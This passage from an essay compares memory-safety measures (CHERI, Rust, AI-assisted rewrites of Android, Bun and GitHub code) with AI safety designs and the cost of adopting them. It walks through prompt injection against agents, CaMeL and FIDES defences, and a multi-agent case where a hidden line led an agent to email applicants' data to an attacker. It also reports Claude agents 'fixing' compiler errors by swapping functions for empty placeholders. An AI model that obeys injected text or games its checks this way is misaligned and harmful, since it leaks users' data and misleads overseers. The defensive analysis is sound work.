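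Compilers are a partial exception, since they are fairly large but have a clear job. CompCert, a C compiler whose central parts are proved correct, has some users in industries such as aviation. Around 2011, researchers at the University of Utah tested C compilers with randomly generated programs and found more than 325 bugs, including many in gcc and its main rival, LLVM. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no case where its verified parts produced wrong code. The few faults they found were in parts the proof didn't cover. Yet gcc and LLVM compile most of the world's C, because they support more processors and produce faster code.

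Cheaper proofs from AI may move this boundary for programs that already have a clear specification.

### How Rust rules out memory errors

Rust requires much less than a full proof. Its compiler checks one general property, memory safety, and programmers don't have to write a specification. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the data when the owner is no longer in use. Other code can borrow the data, but the compiler allows either any number of borrowers that only read or a single one that may write, and no borrower may outlast the owner. If a program holds a pointer to the first item in a list and then adds another item, the list may have to move to a larger block of memory, which would leave the pointer aimed at freed memory. A C++ compiler accepts this program, but Rust's rejects it if the program uses the pointer again after the addition, because adding an item requires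 write access while the pointer still has read access. The compiler can't predict every position a program will look up in a list, so the program checks those positions as it runs and halts if one is out of range.

Some jobs, such as controlling hardware or calling a C library, need operations that the compiler can't check. Programmers must put these in blocks marked `unsafe`, which at least shows reviewers where to look. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks, according to Vander Stoep.

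### Android's record

The Android team began to move new development to memory-safe languages around 2019. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities that year to 24% in 2024. The share dropped below 20% in 2025. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025), so the share did not shrink just because other kinds of bug became more common.

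No comparable 2026 figure for memory errors as a share of vulnerabilities seems to be public yet. Arghire (2026) reports in *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities* that Android's November update alone fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities of all kinds. With totals that high, the share could keep falling even if the number of memory errors rose.

Most of Android's code was still in unsafe languages in 2024. Google left nearly all of the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs, and mainly changed the language it used for new code.

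### Why old code gets safer

This worked because most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. As people use and test the code, they find the bugs and fix them. Google models the time a bug survives as an exponential distribution. If bugs last λ years on average, the fraction still present after t years is

e^(−t/λ).

Bugs in Android and Chromium last about 2.5 years on average. A broader study of open-source software found longer lifetimes, and the figure Google takes from it implies an average of about 4.1 years.

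| Age of the code | Bugs left if they last 2.5 years on average | Bugs left if they last 4.1 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| New | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 years | 37% | 54% |
| 5 years | 14% | 30% |
| 10 years | 2% | 9% |

On the shorter estimate, a million lines of five-year-old C++ contain about as many vulnerabilities as 135,000 new lines. A team that can write a million lines of Rust should therefore use them for new features before rewriting old ones.

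Google also simulated a codebase that doubles every six years and takes ten years to switch its new code to safe languages. The number of memory errors dropped sharply, even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing, because that code was getting older on average.

The model leaves out bugs that everyone has missed, even for 20 years, because researchers can measure a bug's lifetime only once somebody has found it. Code also doesn't get safer with age if nobody examines it. AI models are now finding bugs much faster than people did, as the mass patching of Chrome shows. They may reveal that old code holds more bugs than the exponential curve predicts, which would strengthen the case for replacing old code, at least until developers had fixed what the models found.

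Meignan--Masson and colleagues saw no decline in database memory errors between 2015 and 2025 comparable to the one in Android, although they warn that their yearly figures are too rough to show a precise trend. The databases they studied are mostly written in C and C++, and even newer ones, such as DuckDB, have memory errors.

### What Google's programmers gained

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory-safety vulnerabilities per million lines. Android's five million lines of Rust have had one, or 0.2 per million, and Google caught it before release. One case is too few for a reliable estimate, but even if four or five others had escaped notice by chance, the density would be only about one per million lines. The Rust code is newer, though, so people have had less time to find its bugs.

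The one Rust bug was a buffer overflow in an `unsafe` part of CrabbyAVIF, a component that decodes images. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Android's hardened memory allocator, which surrounds large blocks of memory with regions the program cannot access. So the Rust redesign still benefited from an add-on protection.

Besides being more secure, Android's Rust code has needed less rework than its C++ code. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as similar C++ changes. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions and spent about 25% less time in review. Google didn't assign the languages at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of code that people chose to write in Rust. But many of the same programmers worked in both languages, and the advantage lasted for several years. If Rust is the cause, a company gains from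 switching to it even if customers never ask for safer software.

Google put much of its effort into making Rust work alongside C++, and gave the Rust Foundation $1 million in 2024 for the same purpose. That compatibility let Chromium switch to Rust decoders for PNG images, web fonts and JSON data from untrusted websites while keeping the surrounding code. Ars Technica's *Google shoehorned Rust into Pixel 10 modem to make legacy code safer* (2026) describes how Google added a Rust component to the phone modem's old C and C++ software instead of rewriting it.

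### Bun moves to Rust in 11 days

Google could avoid a rewrite because Android keeps growing and its old code keeps improving. Bun's developers, by contrast, kept having to fix memory errors despite continuous automated testing. Bun runs JavaScript outside a browser, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. It was written in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer.

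In May 2026 Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, used Anthropic's Claude to translate all 535,496 lines into Rust. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes the steps:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with the model working out how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust. Claude then analysed how long each piece of data needed to live, which Rust has to know and Zig doesn't.
2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated the other files in parallel. Two further copies reviewed each translation, with instructions to assume that it was wrong.
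3. The first complete version produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the models divided among themselves and fixed. At one point they "fixed" functions by replacing them with empty placeholders, until Sumner changed the instructions.
4. The models then worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed on six combinations of operating system and processor.

The tests mattered most. They are written in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript, so they could check the Rust program exactly as they had checked the Zig one. A full run makes over a million checks.

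Sumner says the AI work cost about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year to do it. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year, the AI work cost a bit less than a quarter as much as the engineers would have. The time saving was far larger, a factor of about 33, and Sumner ruled out a year without new features or fixes.

### GitHub's gradual move

GitHub's rewrite took longer and carried less risk. The company moved the software that runs its Copilot coding agent from TypeScript to Rust, one component at a time, and kept releasing new versions throughout. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. Engineer's Codex (2026), in *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, gives most of the other figures:

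| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old language | Zig | TypeScript |
| Size | 535,496 lines of old code | More than 800,000 lines of new code |
| Time | 11 days | About three and a half months |
| AI bill | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Estimate without AI | Three engineers for a year | A whole team for a year or two |
| Method | Everything at once | One component at a time, with 135 releases on the way |

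GitHub's AI bill doesn't include about three weeks of Toub's time or the work of the team that supported him. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 sets of changes, which people reviewed.

This is better evidence about cost than about safety, because TypeScript already protects programs against memory errors. GitHub wanted a runtime that other programs could embed without V8, the engine that runs TypeScript after it is compiled to JavaScript. Removing V8 may also make the product safer, because V8 is largely written in C++, but that wasn't the main aim.

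### How good are the results?

By July 2026, Bun's Rust version had introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and then broke), and its developers had fixed them all. The Rust version also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig release. In one test that bundled the same project 2,000 times, the Zig version ended up using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the Rust version 0.6. The Rust version was 2–5% faster in most published tests. Anthropic has used it in Claude Code since June.

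Some of these improvements came from work Sumner's team did after the translation. Anthropic also owns Bun and sells the model that translated it, so outside measurements would be more convincing. Still, the number of regressions is fairly reassuring for a program of this size, and Sumner explains several of them in detail.

Most of the bugs arose where code that looks the same behaves differently in Zig and Rust. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust's `debug_assert!` is removed from release builds along with its contents. The translation put an important step inside a `debug_assert!`, so the program worked in testing and failed for some users. Rust's compiler couldn't catch this because the bug didn't violate memory safety.

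In another regression, the models copied an old mistake from the Zig code that could write one place past the end of a list, and a new mistake let real projects reach that point. On Linux and macOS, the Zig version had no check to stop such a write. Rust added protection, so the Rust version crashed instead of corrupting memory.

About 4% of Bun's Rust code is in `unsafe` blocks, about the same share as in Android. Bun still depends on large C and C++ components, including its JavaScript engine, and Rust does not prevent errors inside them.

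A smaller project had even cleaner results. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used AI to move parts of a JavaScript engine from C++ to about 25,000 lines of Rust in two weeks. The developer checked that both versions produced identical output and reported no regressions. As in the larger project, an extensive set of tests already existed.

For GitHub's runtime, Engineer's Codex relays large improvements in start-up time and memory use. These are useful but don't show how many new faults the rewrite introduced. All these accounts also come from people who finished their rewrites, and teams that gave up have less reason to write about the attempt.

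### Are rewrites still too expensive?

The best-known statement of the old rule comes from the programmer Joel Spolsky, who wrote in 2000 that rewriting code from scratch was the worst strategic mistake a software company could make. His example was Netscape, whose browser lost ground during a long rewrite. AI has clearly weakened the cost argument against rewriting. At Bun's price of about 31 cents a line, translating MySQL's four million lines would cost roughly $1.2 million. Meignan--Masson and colleagues still say rewriting such systems is often prohibitively expensive, and the price per line might well be higher for a database that handles many users at once. But the AI bill alone would no longer stop a large company from attempting such a rewrite.

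Spolsky's other argument has held up better. He argued that old code contains fixes for years of forgotten problems, and that a company that throws the code away will run into them again. Babushka (2026), in *Most rewrites serve the engineer, not the business*, considers this the stronger argument. Engineer's Codex, which is enthusiastic about rewrites, concedes that agents tend to miss this kind of hidden behaviour.

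Sumner partly avoided the problem by translating the program almost line by line, which kept even the odd-looking fixes. This is much safer than rewriting it from a description of what it should do, but it also keeps the old design, including many of the pointers that now need `unsafe` blocks. Bun's developers expect to spend more time cleaning these up.

So the old rule is now too strong for a program with thorough tests, especially one like Bun, whose code was still changing and producing memory errors. The case for translating old code that rarely changes is weaker. By Google's figures, such code has few vulnerabilities left to remove, and a translation might add new faults of other kinds. Much of the software in industrial machines and network equipment also has few automated tests, so nobody could check a translation the way Sumner did. Owners of such code might prefer to recompile it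 for CHERI.

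## How well the AI designs match capability hardware

CHERI, guaranteed safe AI, Scientist AI and tool AI all require people to give up something that works today in return for more safety. The six questions bring out how much the designs differ:

| Question | CHERI | Guaranteed safe AI | Scientist AI | Tool AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it guarantee? | No memory access outside a capability's bounds and permissions, if software sets them correctly | A limit on the probability of a specified harm, if the world model is accurate or cautious enough | A limit, of unknown size, on the chance that training yields a predictor that hides risks | No action without a person's decision, but no limit on harm |
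| What must people replace? | The chip, and a small share of the source code | Open-ended tasks, and in one version the networks and chips too | Training data, training objective and model, or almost nothing if it is only a guardrail | The links between general models and the tools they act with |
| What does it cost to run? | A few per cent of speed on standard benchmarks, more with revocation or in some programs | Unknown: time to find proofs, and safe actions refused | Unknown: repeated estimates, and probably weaker results on long tasks | People's time |
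| Does existing work still run? | Yes, but without memory protection until someone recompiles it | Models do, open-ended agents don't | Under a guardrail, yes. In the full design, no | Chat assistants do, general agents mostly don't |
| Does the first adopter gain? | A maker of small devices may, a chip maker only if software follows | The buyer of a verified component does, the seller of a general assistant probably not | The user of a guardrail does, a company that replaces its main model takes a gamble | Only where a person has to approve each step anyway |
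| Who pays? | Governments at first, then chip and software makers | British taxpayers, then whoever wants the guarantee | Donors and taxpayers, then AI companies | Users through their time, developers through lost sales |

The entries in the last two rows are fairly similar across the table. Public money has paid for much of the early work on every design except tool AI, and the first adopter gains most reliably from a limited version. The other rows contain differences that could make the comparison invalid.

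### An exact rule for memory, none for harm

A CHERI processor can check every write without anyone having to judge whether the write is harmful. Guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI's guardrail both need a definition of harm, and nobody has one that covers everything a general assistant does.

But CHERI doesn't exactly define what its users want either. They want programs without security holes, and CHERI enforces a narrower rule about memory. An attacker can exploit a missing permission check without breaking that rule, but the rule is still worth enforcing because so many attacks do break it. Microsoft estimated in 2020 that CHERI and other protections together would have stopped at least two thirds of the memory-safety vulnerabilities reported to the company in 2019. An AI design could likewise succeed without defining harm if it enforced an exact rule that an AI would have to break to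 cause most serious harms.

None of the three proposals has quite found a rule like CHERI's. A list of forbidden DNA sequences is exact but covers a tiny part of what could go wrong. Consequence invariance has a mathematical definition, but it applies to training, and testers would struggle to confirm it from a finished model's behaviour. Tool AI comes closest, since software can easily enforce a rule that nothing happens until a person approves. But people approve harmful things, especially if they have only seconds to judge each one. The lack of such a rule weakens the comparison more than any other difference, because CHERI owes so much of its strength to the exactness of its rule.

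### Designs that exist only in part

Researchers with working chips can correct their first estimates, as they did with MicroPython on Morello. Nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose gatekeeper or a full Scientist AI. In July LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing power for training and evaluating "core components" of Scientist AI at scale.

Both designs more closely match the capability system that Dennis and Van Horn described in 1966, which existed only on paper. The machines that followed ranged from Plessey's fairly simple one to Intel's very slow one. The two "unknown" entries in the table could likewise turn out to be small or too large to be practical, and CHERI's overhead of a few per cent doesn't indicate which.

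Tool AI doesn't have this problem. Companies have sold it for years, and its main cost is easy to measure with a clock.

### Recompiling a program and retraining a model

A C program's source code describes what the program does, and a compiler can usually turn it into a CHERI version that behaves the same. This is why CHERI's developers could adapt so much desktop software so quickly.

The nearest thing a trained model has to source code in this sense is its training data and training software. If developers use these to train again with a different objective, they get a different model, which may not be able to do what customers relied on the old one for. Sumner could check the translation of Bun against its existing tests, but no set of tests covers everything people use a general assistant for.

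Developers can also train a new network to copy an old one's answers. This would defeat the purpose of Scientist AI, because the copy would pick up the imitation and flattery the design is meant to remove. Tegmark's toy example, in which a network that adds numbers was turned into a Python program, is closer to recompilation. No known method does the same for a large language model.

However, this difference matters only for designs that replace the network, such as the full Scientist AI. Tool AI and verifiers that check outputs can work with today's weights.

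### Lost speed and lost work

A program normally gives the same answer on CHERI as on a conventional processor but runs slightly slower, and a buyer can make up for a 5% slowdown with a slightly faster processor. The AI designs can also leave tasks undone. A gatekeeper may refuse a safe plan, and Scientist AI may fail at a long programming task. A faster computer might help the gatekeeper find a proof, but not if the task has no specification.

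Customers pay AI companies for finished work, so they would probably notice this loss sooner than a slowdown. The 10% limit on overhead that held for memory protections may therefore be too high for AI, although there are too few cases to know what the limit is.

### Where AI developers have it easier

CHERI can spread only as old equipment and code are replaced. A telephone company keeps its hardware until it has earned back the price, and Android still contains C++ from many years ago. AI companies replace their leading models every few months and run most of them in their own data centres, so a company that adopted a new design could move its customers to it very quickly. These frequent replacements give developers regular chances to switch, but the advantage is limited because a new model usually inherits much of its data, software and training methods from the last one, and Scientist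 AI would change those.

Adopting Scientist AI would also require agreement from fewer companies than adopting capability hardware does. The Munich researchers couldn't port MySQL to CHERI because someone else's encryption library wasn't ready. A leading AI company trains the model, writes the software around it and sells the product, much as Apple controls both its chips and its operating system. It could adopt Scientist AI without waiting for a compiler maker or a standards body.

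Developers can also add a single component beside an existing model, which is how LawZero plans to start. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, said in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026) that LawZero might work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian AI developer, to build its method into their products. A completely new model would come "maybe at the end". CHERI similarly lets an operating system isolate an old program as a whole, but someone has to buy the chip first.

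### CaMeL puts rules around an unchanged model

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind published in 2025, is partway between an add-on and a redesign. It protects agents against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent reads, such as an email or web page. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed it after two and a half years of "alarmingly little progress". CaMeL builds on Willison's idea of dividing the work between two language models.

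Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a list of job applicants and send the summary to Julie. One applicant has added a line telling the agent to email the whole list to an outside address. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

1. A privileged model sees the user's request and a description of the available tools, but not the list. It writes a short program that fetches the list, has it summarised and sends the summary to Julie.
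2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the list in a variable that the privileged model never reads.
3. A quarantined model reads the list and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it can't send anything.
4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value, recording where the value came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. Before each tool call it checks the labels against a policy and can refuse the call.

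The hidden line may spoil the summary, but the program has no step that emails the list, and text in the list cannot add one. At most, untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches the interpreter takes.

CaMeL calls its labels capabilities, but they limit where a piece of data may go, whereas a CHERI capability gives a program the right to access some memory. The overall designs are similar because both leave an unreliable component (a C program or a language model) largely unchanged and put an exact check outside it that an attacker can't influence by persuasion.

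CaMeL's rule is exact because it concerns where instructions come from, not whether they are harmful, so it covers only some dangers. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill according to a file, and an attacker has replaced the file, paying the attacker still follows the plan. CaMeL also depends on the privileged model being trustworthy. A model with harmful goals of its own could write a harmful program, so CaMeL doesn't solve the problem that led Bengio to Scientist AI.

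CaMeL's guarantee is also less well supported than CHERI's. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) point out in *The LLMbda Calculus* that CaMeL has no proof of soundness, and they found leaks in its interpreter. For example, the interpreter marks a variable as secret only if the program changes it. If the program skips a change because a bank balance is high, the variable keeps its public label even though its unchanged value reveals something about the balance. They built an alternative whose interpreter has computer-checked proofs.

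### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL originally stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection, with comparable task performance. Later tests found larger losses in performance. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 professional tasks that required several steps and several cooperating agents. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers had switched off the policies on data, so the loss came from the other half of the design. Many tasks failed because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data and couldn't add a step when the data showed that one was needed.

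The policies can cost even more. Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with three attempts at each of 16 tasks:

| Model | Tasks completed with policies off | Tasks completed with policies on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |

With the policies on, no attack succeeded in any completed run. With GPT-5.2, the verified alternative completed 36 of 48 tasks with its own checks on. It did better partly because its plans may exempt chosen data from the checks. Two of 1,296 attacks across three models got through, both versions of the replaced payment file.

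CaMeL works less reliably with weaker models. *CapLite* (Nakayama, 2026) tested 15 models with downloadable weights, most of them small, and found that CaMeL's programs failed to run in up to 68% of attempts. Nakayama's simpler design allows an action only if the user has named the recipient, amount or other target in the request. It completed about as many tasks under attack as CaMeL (29.0% against 27.2%) while processing 17,100 tokens, or fragments of text, per attempt. That is 18% of CaMeL's total, which implies about 95,000 tokens for CaMeL. So part of CaMeL's overhead comes from its first version rather than from the idea, as with the Intel 432. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters.

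In a second test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL cut the average share of successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%. But most of the attacks that succeeded without CaMeL were against two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without it, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. A developer who looked only at these results might conclude that better training had made CaMeL unnecessary.

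That would be a mistake if attackers can adapt. Zero successes in 949 attempts is still compatible with a true success rate of about 0.4%, or one in 250, and an attacker can easily send more than 250 emails. The test also used a fixed set of attacks. Training makes attacks less likely to succeed, as memory tagging does, while CaMeL rules out a whole class of attack. But it is harder to persuade people to adopt CaMeL when training already looks good on tests.

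### Every agent and every tool has to take part

Peters-Gill and colleagues also showed that CaMeL can fail when several agents work together, even if each agent uses it. In a test similar to the job applicant example, one agent fetched the list and another sent the message. The agent in charge put the summary into a written instruction to the second agent, which treated the whole text as a trusted request. The second agent then included the hidden line in its plan and emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

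The vulnerable program umount failed in a similar way, because its own code had a canary but a shared library did not. To fix the problem, the researchers made agents pass untrusted data separately from instructions. After this change, no attack succeeded. It lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

Someone also has to document the exact format of each tool's output, because the privileged model writes its program before any tool has returned a result. This is a modest, one-time job for each tool, much like the small code changes for CHERI. But many companies own the tools, which weakens the advantage AI developers get from controlling their own products.

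### Products that borrow from CaMeL

No large AI company appears to have made CaMeL the default for its agents, but parts of the idea have spread. Google's Chrome browser checks its agent's proposed actions with a second model that never sees raw web content. Parker (2025) says in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* that CaMeL partly inspired this design. The check still relies on a model's judgement, so it adds a layer of protection but not the guarantee that CaMeL's interpreter provides.

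Microsoft has stayed closer to the original principle. Its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduces FIDES, a related design that labels data and checks the labels before each tool call. FIDES requires no changes to the model. Since May 2026, Microsoft's toolkit for building agents has included it as an experimental feature that developers have to switch on. GitHub's command-line coding agent has a similar experimental option that covers only some tools.

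Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example of how the labels combine. Alex's agent reads one email from Priya, with confidential sales figures, and another from Marco, who asks about sales. A reply that draws on both may go only to people entitled to read both:

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

The agent therefore has to ask Alex before it answers Marco. Combining data can shrink the set of permitted readers but never expand it, just as a program can't derive a CHERI capability with more rights than the original.

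FIDES also makes one of the same compromises as CHERI. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the software treats that tool's data as trusted and public. This default keeps existing tools working but can leave a security gap, and Microsoft is asking developers whether it should make the default stricter. Faily criticised some of CHERI's compiler settings for the same kind of trade-off.

AI developers seem to want a mixture of fixed rules and classifiers. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, credits CaMeL with a deterministic guarantee. But it says fixed rules alone may not strike the right balance between security and usefulness, and suggests combining them with classifiers.

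### Which versions are really redesigns?

The full Scientist AI belongs with CHERI among the designs that are hardest to adopt. It is probably even harder to adopt than CHERI, because it can't use old models, while a CHERI chip runs old programs from the first day. Guaranteed safe AI belongs in this group too if it has to cover a general assistant, because most of the assistant's present work would have to stop until somebody wrote specifications for it. Tegmark and Omohundro's version would require the most change, since it would replace the chips as well.

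The same two proposals also have forms that are much easier to adopt. Buyers can add a verified firewall or a Scientist AI guardrail and keep everything else. The history of the canary or memory tagging is a better guide to how these add-ons would fare than the long, difficult effort to get CHERI adopted. But they also guarantee less, because the firewall protects only one component and the guardrail doesn't change the goals of the agent it watches.

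CaMeL ranks in the middle. It works with existing models but needs a new interpreter, documented tools and a different way of planning. Even with the strongest models, it reduces the amount of work completed by more than a tenth.

Tool AI doesn't fit well anywhere on this scale, because it requires very little rebuilding but could lose a company a huge amount of income. Drexler's version is cheap because it allows agents with bounded tasks, and so resembles many products already on sale. Karnofsky's version would end most of a company's agent business. Aguirre's version also needs governments to enforce limits on computing, which puts it at the costly end for reasons largely unrelated to engineering.

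## What the record predicts for AI developers in competition

Compiler makers took up the stack canary because it cost them almost nothing. No phone maker has taken up CHERI, because it would cost a great deal before it earned anything. An inequality makes the comparison explicit. A developer will switch to a safer design if

L + B > S + R + D.

All five terms are sums of money over the same period, such as five years:

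- **L** is the loss that the developer avoids and would otherwise have borne itself. Harm to other people counts only if courts, insurers or customers make the developer pay for it, and a company can't lose more than it has.
- **B** is what buyers pay extra for safety.
- **S** is the one-off cost of switching, such as new chips and recompiled programs for CHERI, or new data and a new training run for Scientist AI.
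- **R** is the added cost of running the new design, including the work it can no longer do.
- **D** is the cost of delay, which is what the developer loses because its rivals keep improving while it rebuilds.

With a canary, the three terms on the right were close to zero, so even a small L was enough. D was modest in most of the computing cases. For example, Apple kept selling iPhones during the five years it spent on its memory protection. For a leading AI company, D may be the largest of the five terms.

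A safer design might also attract staff. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became interested in the practice after a few candidates gave them that reason. Mowshowitz (2026) worries in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that some candidates may name a practice only to show that they fit in. The effect is probably real, but it should be weaker for a redesign than for practices that rivals can copy quickly.

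### What a year's pause would cost

GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, and the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If a developer level with the leader spent a year rebuilding and returned with a model only as good as its old one, it would be about 14 points behind. That is slightly more than the gap between OpenAI's o1-mini, released in September 2024, and GPT-5, released eleven months later.

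It would also be behind models that anyone can download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that on 3 December 2026 the best of these open-weight models, Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best closed models by 93 days. At 14 points a year, that lag is worth

14 × 93/365 ≈ 3.6 points.

The best open-weight model would overtake the paused developer after about three months and be 10.4 points ahead after a year. The conversion is approximate, because Raschka measured the lag on other benchmarks. Different assumptions give different results:

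| Assumption | Compared with the leader | Compared with the best open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One-year pause | 14 points behind | 10.4 behind |
| Six-month pause | 7 behind | 3.4 behind |
| Three-month pause | 3.5 behind | About level |
| Six-week pause | 1.6 behind | 2.0 ahead |
| One-year pause, open-weight models start 8 points behind | 14 behind | 6 behind |
| One-year pause, open-weight models start nine months behind | 14 behind | 3.5 behind |
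| One-year pause, all progress speeds up to 20 points a year | 20 behind | 14.9 behind |
| One-year pause, all progress slows to 7 points a year | 7 behind | 5.2 behind |
| No pause, but a fifth of research effort goes into the rebuild for a year | 2.8 behind | 0.8 ahead |

The 8-point gap is Epoch AI's average for 2026. The nine-month lag is the middle of the range that *How far behind are open models?* found on tests with private questions, where open-weight models do worse than on public ones. In every row with a full year's pause, the developer ends up behind an open-weight model that its customers could download for free.

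Progress may also be faster than the trend. Epoch AI put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 in its newsletter of 11 November 2026, about six points above the trend line and at the top of the range it had projected for that week.

Catching up would also be hard. To close a 14-point gap in two years, the developer would have to gain 21 points a year while rivals gained 14. Unlike a one-time pause, a design that improves more slowly falls further behind every year. Before reasoning models, the best score rose by only 6 points a year. If a design without rewards for outcomes returned to that rate, it would fall another 8 points behind each year. That assumption is pessimistic for Scientist AI, whose explainer is meant to do some of the reasoning that those models do.

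Customers would notice at different times. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from METR, a research group that measures how long a task, in human working time, a model can complete about half the time. For closed models this length doubles every 5.5 months, so in a year it grows by a factor of

2^(12/5.5) ≈ 4.5.

A developer that paused when its model could do twelve-hour tasks would return to face rivals whose models could do 54-hour tasks. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both handle tasks under eight hours. So the paused developer would lose customers with long tasks to other leading companies and have to compete on price for the rest.

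The companies' own remarks suggest that they consider delays of weeks significant. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI paused training for 11 days in September 2026, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), and said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Epoch AI's trend rises by 0.4 points in 11 days. Both companies have an interest in making their sacrifices sound large, but a year is more than eight times as long as Anthropic's delay and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

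Putting a price on D takes more guesswork. Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year in October. Suppose that a year's pause cost it a tenth of one year's revenue, or $8.1 billion, and that a disaster would cost the company $500 billion. Leaving the other terms aside, the pause would pay for itself if the new design lowered the chance of the disaster by

8.1 / 500 ≈ 1.6 percentage points

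over the whole period. That is a fairly low bar for anyone who takes the danger seriously. But if falling behind free models cost a full year's revenue, the chance would have to fall by 16 points. A company with $900 billion of purchase and lease commitments might not survive such a loss, since most of its bills would stay the same. The answer therefore depends heavily on two numbers that nobody can measure: how many customers would leave and how much safer the new design would be.

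### Replacing a leading model

Without a legal requirement, a binding agreement or a major disaster, a leading developer is very unlikely to replace its main models with the full Scientist AI or put its general assistant behind a guaranteed safe gatekeeper. A reasonable estimate of the chance by the end of 2030 is below 5%. The same goes for withdrawing general agents and selling only tools, where S is tiny but R includes much of the company's income.

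The closest computing case is CHERI in phones, where even Apple chose memory tagging instead. No leading supplier of a general-purpose product in the computing cases gave up a profitable design for safety alone. That is a small sample, and AI companies have it easier in one respect because they replace their models so often. Their frequent replacement of models is the main reason not to put the estimate close to zero.

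If replacement happens, it will probably start as a side project. Assuming progress is proportional to effort, a company that put a fifth of its research effort into a new design would fall 2.8 points behind in a year and would still be slightly ahead of the open-weight models. But the new model would eventually have to compete with the old one inside the company, and managers would see lost sales long before they saw any benefit from avoiding disasters.

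### Narrow, high-stakes work

The terms look different for a company that sells control software for power grids or medical equipment. Its customers don't switch suppliers because a rival's model has gained a few points on a general index, so D is small. Some customers can't use AI at all without a guarantee, which raises B. The task is limited enough to write a specification for, which keeps S low.

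Verified cryptography and seL4 support this forecast most directly, because both went into products with a clear specification. Plessey's telephone exchanges and the first CHERIoT chips fit the pattern too, although SCI Semiconductor's small order book suggests that such markets can stay small for years.

Safety guarantees are less likely to be achieved the more of the physical world they have to cover. There is perhaps an 80% chance that, by the end of 2030, operators of critical systems will routinely use software that AI wrote together with a machine-checked proof. AI already writes individual programs with such proofs. The chance is much lower, perhaps one in three, for a gatekeeper that proves each of an AI's actions safe relative to a model of a power grid, because ARIA has yet to finish the tools and the grid's operators would also have to trust the model. It is far lower still for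 guarantees about human bodies or behaviour.

### A component beside existing models

A company that adds a component to an existing model doesn't have to stop training, so D almost disappears and S is small. The decision then depends mostly on R. The best precedents are canaries, memory tagging and Android's gradual switch to Rust.

Exact rules on an agent's actions, like those in CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, will very probably become standard in some form by 2030. A 90% chance seems fair, since two large companies already offer experimental versions. Developers will probably apply the rules first to a few actions, such as payments and messages to strangers, because CaMeL's full design reduces the number of tasks an agent completes by more than most developers will accept.

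There is perhaps a one in five chance that a leading company will use a Scientist AI guardrail in its products over the same period. This is harder because each company can train its own classifier to do a similar job. LawZero would have to show that its predictor catches harmful actions that such a classifier misses, which it hasn't yet done.

The delay term also applies to guardrails, because a guardrail must be able to evaluate the plans of the agent it watches, and the agent gains 14 points a year. LawZero's largest funding commitment, up to C$300 million, is roughly Anthropic's daily revenue. If LawZero's predictor were only as good as the best open-weight model, it would be 3.6 points behind the agents it supervised, which may be tolerable. If it were a year behind, it would have to evaluate plans by models that can do tasks several times as long as it could. LawZero could avoid this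 by adapting a developer's latest model, but the guardrail might then inherit the faults that Scientist AI is supposed to remove.

### What laws and buyers could change

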